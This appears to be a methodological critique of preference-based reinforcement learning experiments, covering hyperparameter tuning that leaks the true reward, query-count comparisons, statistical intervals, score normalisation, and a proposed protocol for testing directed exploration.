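Both the 2014 and the 2016 learner compared a new trajectory with the best one so far. This halves the viewing time if the judge remembers the best trajectory, which Akrour and colleagues assumed the judge would. All trajectories must start in the same state, or the preference may reflect an easier start.

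Keeping a single best trajectory is risky when the judge makes mistakes. Suppose the learner has already found the best trajectory it will ever produce, and the judge wrongly prefers the challenger 10% of the time. The best trajectory's chance of winning 25 comparisons in a row is 0.9²⁵, or about 7%. Once it loses, the learner still uses the old answers to estimate the utility, but it makes later comparisons against a worse reference. A learner can reduce this problem by choosing its reference based on all answers so far instead of only the last one.

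Wilson and colleagues compared their active selection rules with random selection, but the random baseline drew its policies from the learner's initial beliefs throughout the run, while the active rules drew theirs from the updated beliefs. The active rules therefore had better-informed policies to choose from, which may explain part of their large gain on mountain car. A cleaner baseline would pick random pairs from the same updated beliefs.

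The timing of questions seems to matter less than the choice of questions. Lee and colleagues tried asking more questions early, more late, and the same number throughout. With an error-free judge and a fixed total, varying the number brought no big gain in most environments. On the four-legged walking task, however, selecting pairs by the learner's uncertainty helped, while spreading the pairs widely over the observed behaviour did no better than random selection.

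### How tuning leaks the hidden reward

A preference learner isn't supposed to have access to the true reward, but the experimenter sees it in every learning curve. If the experimenter tries several settings and keeps the one with the highest return, the true reward has influenced the learner.

In the 2016 study, Wirth and colleagues hand-tuned the limit ε on policy change, the sigmoid's steepness m and the prior's width σ. They don't report how many values they tried. If they had tried nine settings with five runs each and 26 answers per run, tuning would have used 1,170 answers, 45 times the number in one published run.

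Tuning can also make results look better by chance. Suppose nine settings are equally good on the acrobot, and returns vary between runs with a standard deviation of 40. The average of five runs then has a standard error of 18, and the best of the nine averages will be too high by about 27 steps on average. New runs with the chosen setting remove this error, but not the advantage of having fitted the setting to the task.

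Tuning can help some algorithms more than others. In 2016, the Bayesian versions had more settings to tune than the linear program, so they had more opportunity to benefit. Lee and colleagues optimised all settings of all algorithms separately for each environment. This treats the algorithms more equally, but the scores still reflect tuning with a reward that a real user wouldn't have.

Some settings can be tuned without a leak. In the 2016 study, a program adjusted the internal settings of the Gaussian process policy after every iteration by minimising its error on data the learner already had. A learner could choose the steepness by checking how well each value predicts answers left out of the fit, though with 26 answers this check would be crude. The check can't choose ε, because ε affects the behaviour the learner produces, so testing each value requires new runs.

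### Tuning on one task and testing on another

To prevent the leak, the experimenter can choose settings for each task using only the other tasks. For the acrobot, the experimenter would run every setting on the gridworld, bicycle and pendulum, and use the one with the highest average normalised score. The acrobot's reward then doesn't influence the settings used to test it.

Tuning on a single task may not be enough. The gridworld learner in Wirth's dissertation did well at every ε, so tuning on gridworld alone would have given little guidance for choosing ε on swing-up, where it mattered.

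The same values of m and σ must also have a comparable effect on each task. Their effect depends on the size of the feature sums, which can be much larger in a 500-step episode than in a 50-step one. Dividing the feature sums by the typical difference between two random trajectories corrects for this without using the reward.

In the 2016 formulas, m and σ are largely redundant. If the weights are written as w = σz, where z has a standard normal prior, the two terms for a preference with feature difference Δψ are

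I(z·Δψ > 0) and 1 / (1 + exp(−mσ z·Δψ)),

where I is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. Only the product mσ affects the beliefs about z. The remaining factor σ multiplies every utility by the same amount, which the policy update cancels by rescaling η to meet the limit ε. Apart from a possible effect on the regularisation used to estimate Q, the experimenter can therefore fix σ at 1 and tune two numbers instead of three.

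Wilson and colleagues went further and used the same noise and prior variances on all four of their tasks. They don't explain how they chose the values, so they may have done some tuning beforehand.

A paper should report the number of comparisons used per run and the total used for tuning, because someone who has to tune again for a new task will need comparisons for tuning in addition to those for the run itself. Someone who adopts the published settings will need only the latter.

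### Why 15 and 20 queries do not compare

The bicycle results of 2012 and 2014, about 20 queries for the older method and 15 for the newer one, are hard to compare directly because the studies used different segment lengths, action spaces, oracles and measures of success.

Wilson and colleagues plotted the average return of the learned policy against the number of queries, but they don't state in the text how many queries it took to solve the bicycle task. The figure of 20 comes from Akrour and colleagues, who presumably read it off that plot. Akrour and colleagues report the average number of interactions their own method needed "to solve the bicycle problem" but don't define a threshold for solving it.

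You can't read the threshold from the plot on the poster by Akrour and colleagues either. The true utility is supposed to be one minus the squared tilt, which lies between 0.956 and 1 for a bicycle that hasn't fallen, if the tilt is in radians. The plot's vertical axis runs from −1.2 to 0.2, so the plotted values must be on some other scale.

A difference in thresholds alone could explain a gap of five queries between published results. Suppose a learner's normalised score after n queries is 1 − exp(−n/8). It reaches 0.8 after 13 queries, 0.9 after 19 and 0.95 after 24. A paper could truthfully report any of these query counts for the same learner. Averaging adds another ambiguity, because the average number of queries that individual runs need to reach the threshold can differ from the number at which the average curve crosses it.

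An experimenter comparing a new algorithm with an old one should run both in the same environment with the same oracle. If the old code isn't available, a reimplementation should first reproduce the published result under the published conditions. If neither is possible, comparing query counts across papers shows at most whether the two methods need answers on a similar scale. A difference between 15 queries and several hundred may be informative, but one between 15 and 20 isn't.

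### Runs, intervals and normalised scores

The quartiles that Wirth and colleagues plotted around the median show how much individual runs vary, not how precisely the experiment measured the median. Sorting the runs gives a simple interval for the median that makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution:

| Runs | Approximate positions of the quartiles | Interval that covers the true median at least 95% of the time |
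|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3rd and 8th | 2nd to 9th run |
| 20 | 6th and 15th | 6th to 15th run |
| 30 | 8th and 23rd | 10th to 21st run |

The quartile band happens to nearly match the interval with 20 runs. It is too narrow with 10, as on the acrobot, so a reader who treats it as an error bar there will be overconfident.

Lee and colleagues report the interquartile mean, which is the average of the middle half of the runs, with 95% confidence intervals. They cite a 2021 paper by Agarwal and colleagues on reliable evaluation and use the open-source library rliable for the calculation. The bootstrap is a common way to get such an interval. The experimenter draws ten runs at random from the original ten, allowing repeats, and recalculates the average. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the averages form the interval.

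The interquartile mean is less sensitive to one strange run than the ordinary mean, and it uses more of the data than the median. But if two runs out of ten fail completely, both fall in the lowest quarter, which the interquartile mean discards. On tasks such as the acrobot, where a run may never reach the goal, the experimenter should also report the share of failed runs and plot each run separately.

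The number of runs limits which differences an experiment can detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference D between two averages at the usual 5% level, each algorithm needs about

n = 16 s² / D²

runs, where s is the standard deviation between runs. If s is 40 steps on the acrobot, a difference of 30 steps requires 29 runs per algorithm. Ten runs can reliably detect only differences of about 50 steps.

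Combining tasks requires a common scale. Lee and colleagues divide the learner's return by that of an agent trained on the true reward. This fails when returns are negative. If the reference agent gets −100 on the acrobot, a learner with −211 would score 2.11 and one with −385 would score 3.85, so the worse learner would look better. A safer formula is

score = (R − R_random) / (R_reference − R_random).

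With a return of −500 for a random policy, the two learners score 0.72 and 0.29. The experimenter should fix both reference values before the test and publish them with the unnormalised returns.

### Measuring the learned utility

Researchers can check the learned utility directly by having the oracle rank a separate set of trajectories and counting how often the utility ranks a pair the same way. These rankings don't count toward the query budget as long as neither the learner nor the person tuning it uses them.

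The set should include random, partly trained and good behaviour from every algorithm in the comparison. A set with only the learner's own trajectories won't reveal errors about states the learner avoided. Results for close and distant pairs should be reported separately, because nearly any utility will rank a good trajectory above a very bad one.

Errors near the top of the ranking usually matter most. The measure nDCG gives them more weight and equals 1 for a perfect ranking. In a robot study described in the 2017 survey by Wirth and colleagues, an expert scored 2,100 trajectories from 1 to 5. After 20 rounds of feedback, the learned utility had an nDCG between 0.78 and 0.93 for the top-ranked trajectory, depending on the type of task.

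Lee and colleagues instead plotted the learned and true rewards over time along trajectories from the trained policy. The two were reasonably well aligned, though on different scales. This kind of plot makes it easy to see where the rewards diverge, but only in states that the final policy visits.

Correlation between the learned and true rewards is a convenient summary on the gridworld, bicycle and pendulum. However, it ignores any constant added to the reward, which can change the policy when episodes end early. It is also undefined on the acrobot, because the true reward doesn't vary. Training a new policy on the frozen utility, as McKinney and colleagues did, works on all four tasks and tests for the errors that affect behaviour.

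### Was directed exploration unnecessary?

The most direct evidence for the 2016 claim that directed exploration, which seeks out informative behaviour, might be unnecessary would come from running the same learner with and without it. Wirth and colleagues made no such comparison, even though their paper points out that the Bayesian version's uncertainty estimates could be used for exploration. The evidence on each task is weaker:

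| Task | Other algorithm in the comparison | Did it use directed exploration? |
|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | Akrour and colleagues, 2014 | Yes |
| Bicycle | None | – |
| Pendulum | None | – |
| Acrobot | EPMC | No |

The 2017 survey by Wirth and colleagues lists EPMC among the methods with undirected exploration, so beating it on the acrobot doesn't show whether directed exploration would have helped. The remaining comparison is on the gridworld, where every square has a reward and the 2014 results probably included judge errors that the 2016 learner didn't face.

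The acrobot should have been the hardest test, but the guaranteed early preference made it easier. The researchers also had time to run only the linear program on it, and that version has no uncertainty estimate to guide exploration. They tested no task with noise, leaving that to future work. Noise could change the answer in either direction, since a learner that seeks uncertain comparisons may also choose pairs that are hard to judge.

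Later results from the same researchers are less favourable to the claim. In Wirth's dissertation, learners got past the swing-up plateau faster with rules designed to pick informative comparisons, and a bonus for uncertain squares helped the weaker gridworld runs. According to the 2017 survey, exploration of the judge's preferences has not been "addressed satisfactorily" and needs efficient methods.

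The 2016 study shows that random exploration can be enough to learn a reasonable policy from a few dozen error-free answers. It doesn't rule out a further benefit from directed exploration, which the dissertation suggests helps on at least two of the four tasks.

### An example protocol

The following experiment tests the claim with two algorithms that differ only in how they explore. Both are the 2016 Bayesian learner with the average weights and undiscounted feature sums. Algorithm R explores randomly. Algorithm D adds a bonus to each state's utility, equal to one standard deviation of the learner's uncertainty about it, both when improving the policy and when choosing a trajectory to show the judge. Before each evaluation, a copy of each policy gets one more update without the bonus, so that D isn't penalised for still exploring.

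| Task | Version and start | Horizon | Oracle prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 2014 board, start in the worst corner | 300 | Higher return |
| Bicycle | Dissertation's equations, start tilted by one degree, fallen bicycle stays in its last state | 300 | Smaller total tilt |
| Pendulum | Gymnasium's cost, start hanging at rest | 200 | Higher return |
| Acrobot | Dissertation's version with the corrected equation, no guaranteed preference | 500 | Fewer steps, tie if both fail |

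The other decisions are the same for every task:

| Decision | Setting |
|---|---|
| Query budget | 30 questions per run, including ties |
| Trajectories | 10 per iteration, with two questions in the first iteration and one in each later iteration |
| Simulated steps per run | 87,000 on the gridworld and bicycle, 58,000 on the pendulum, up to 145,000 on the acrobot |
| Judges | One error-free, one with logistic errors calibrated to 10%, both reporting exact ties |
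| Baselines | Constant rewards of +1 and −1, coin-toss answers, training on the true reward |
| Tuning | ε of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4 and mσ of 0.3, 1 or 3, with five error-free runs per setting and task |
| Choice of settings | Best average score on the other three tasks |
| Final test | 30 new runs per algorithm, task and judge |
| Main result | Difference in average normalised score after 30 questions, with a bootstrap interval |
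| Other results | Every run, share of failed runs, ranking of separate pairs, score of a retrained policy |

Tuning uses 5,400 comparisons per algorithm, and the final test uses 7,200. The final bicycle score comes from 30,000-step rides with varied starting tilts. The main result uses the ordinary mean because the claim covers failed runs too.

"Unnecessary" is a claim that a difference is small, so failing to find a significant difference doesn't support it. The experimenter has to say in advance how large a benefit would matter. Here the margin is 0.1, which is 40 steps on the acrobot if the random and reference returns are −500 and −100. The 95% interval for D's score minus R's can then lead to different conclusions on each task:

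| Example interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| −0.04 to 0.06 | Directed exploration adds too little to matter |
| −0.20 to −0.05 | Directed exploration does harm |
| 0.13 to 0.31 | Directed exploration is needed |
| −0.03 to 0.17 | Undecided, more runs needed |

The experiment supports the claim if the upper end of the interval is below 0.1 on all four tasks with both judges. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.1 and the algorithms are equally good, 30 runs give about an 80% chance of this outcome.

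The claim fails as a general statement if the lower end of the interval is above 0.1 in even one of the eight conditions. Because eight conditions give eight chances to find such a result by luck, the experimenter should use 99.4% intervals for this decision. If D has a clear advantage only with the noisy judge, the claim would apply only to error-free answers. If D has an advantage only on the acrobot, and fewer of its runs never succeed, this would show that random exploration is inadequate for finding a first success but may be enough afterwards.

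The comparison on the acrobot task is the most likely to remain inconclusive. If half the runs fail with a score of 0 and the rest reach 0.7, the standard deviation is 0.35, and matching the precision of the other tasks would take nearly 370 runs per algorithm and judge. A pilot of a few dozen runs, kept separate from the final test, can show whether scores vary this much before the experimenter decides how many runs to use.
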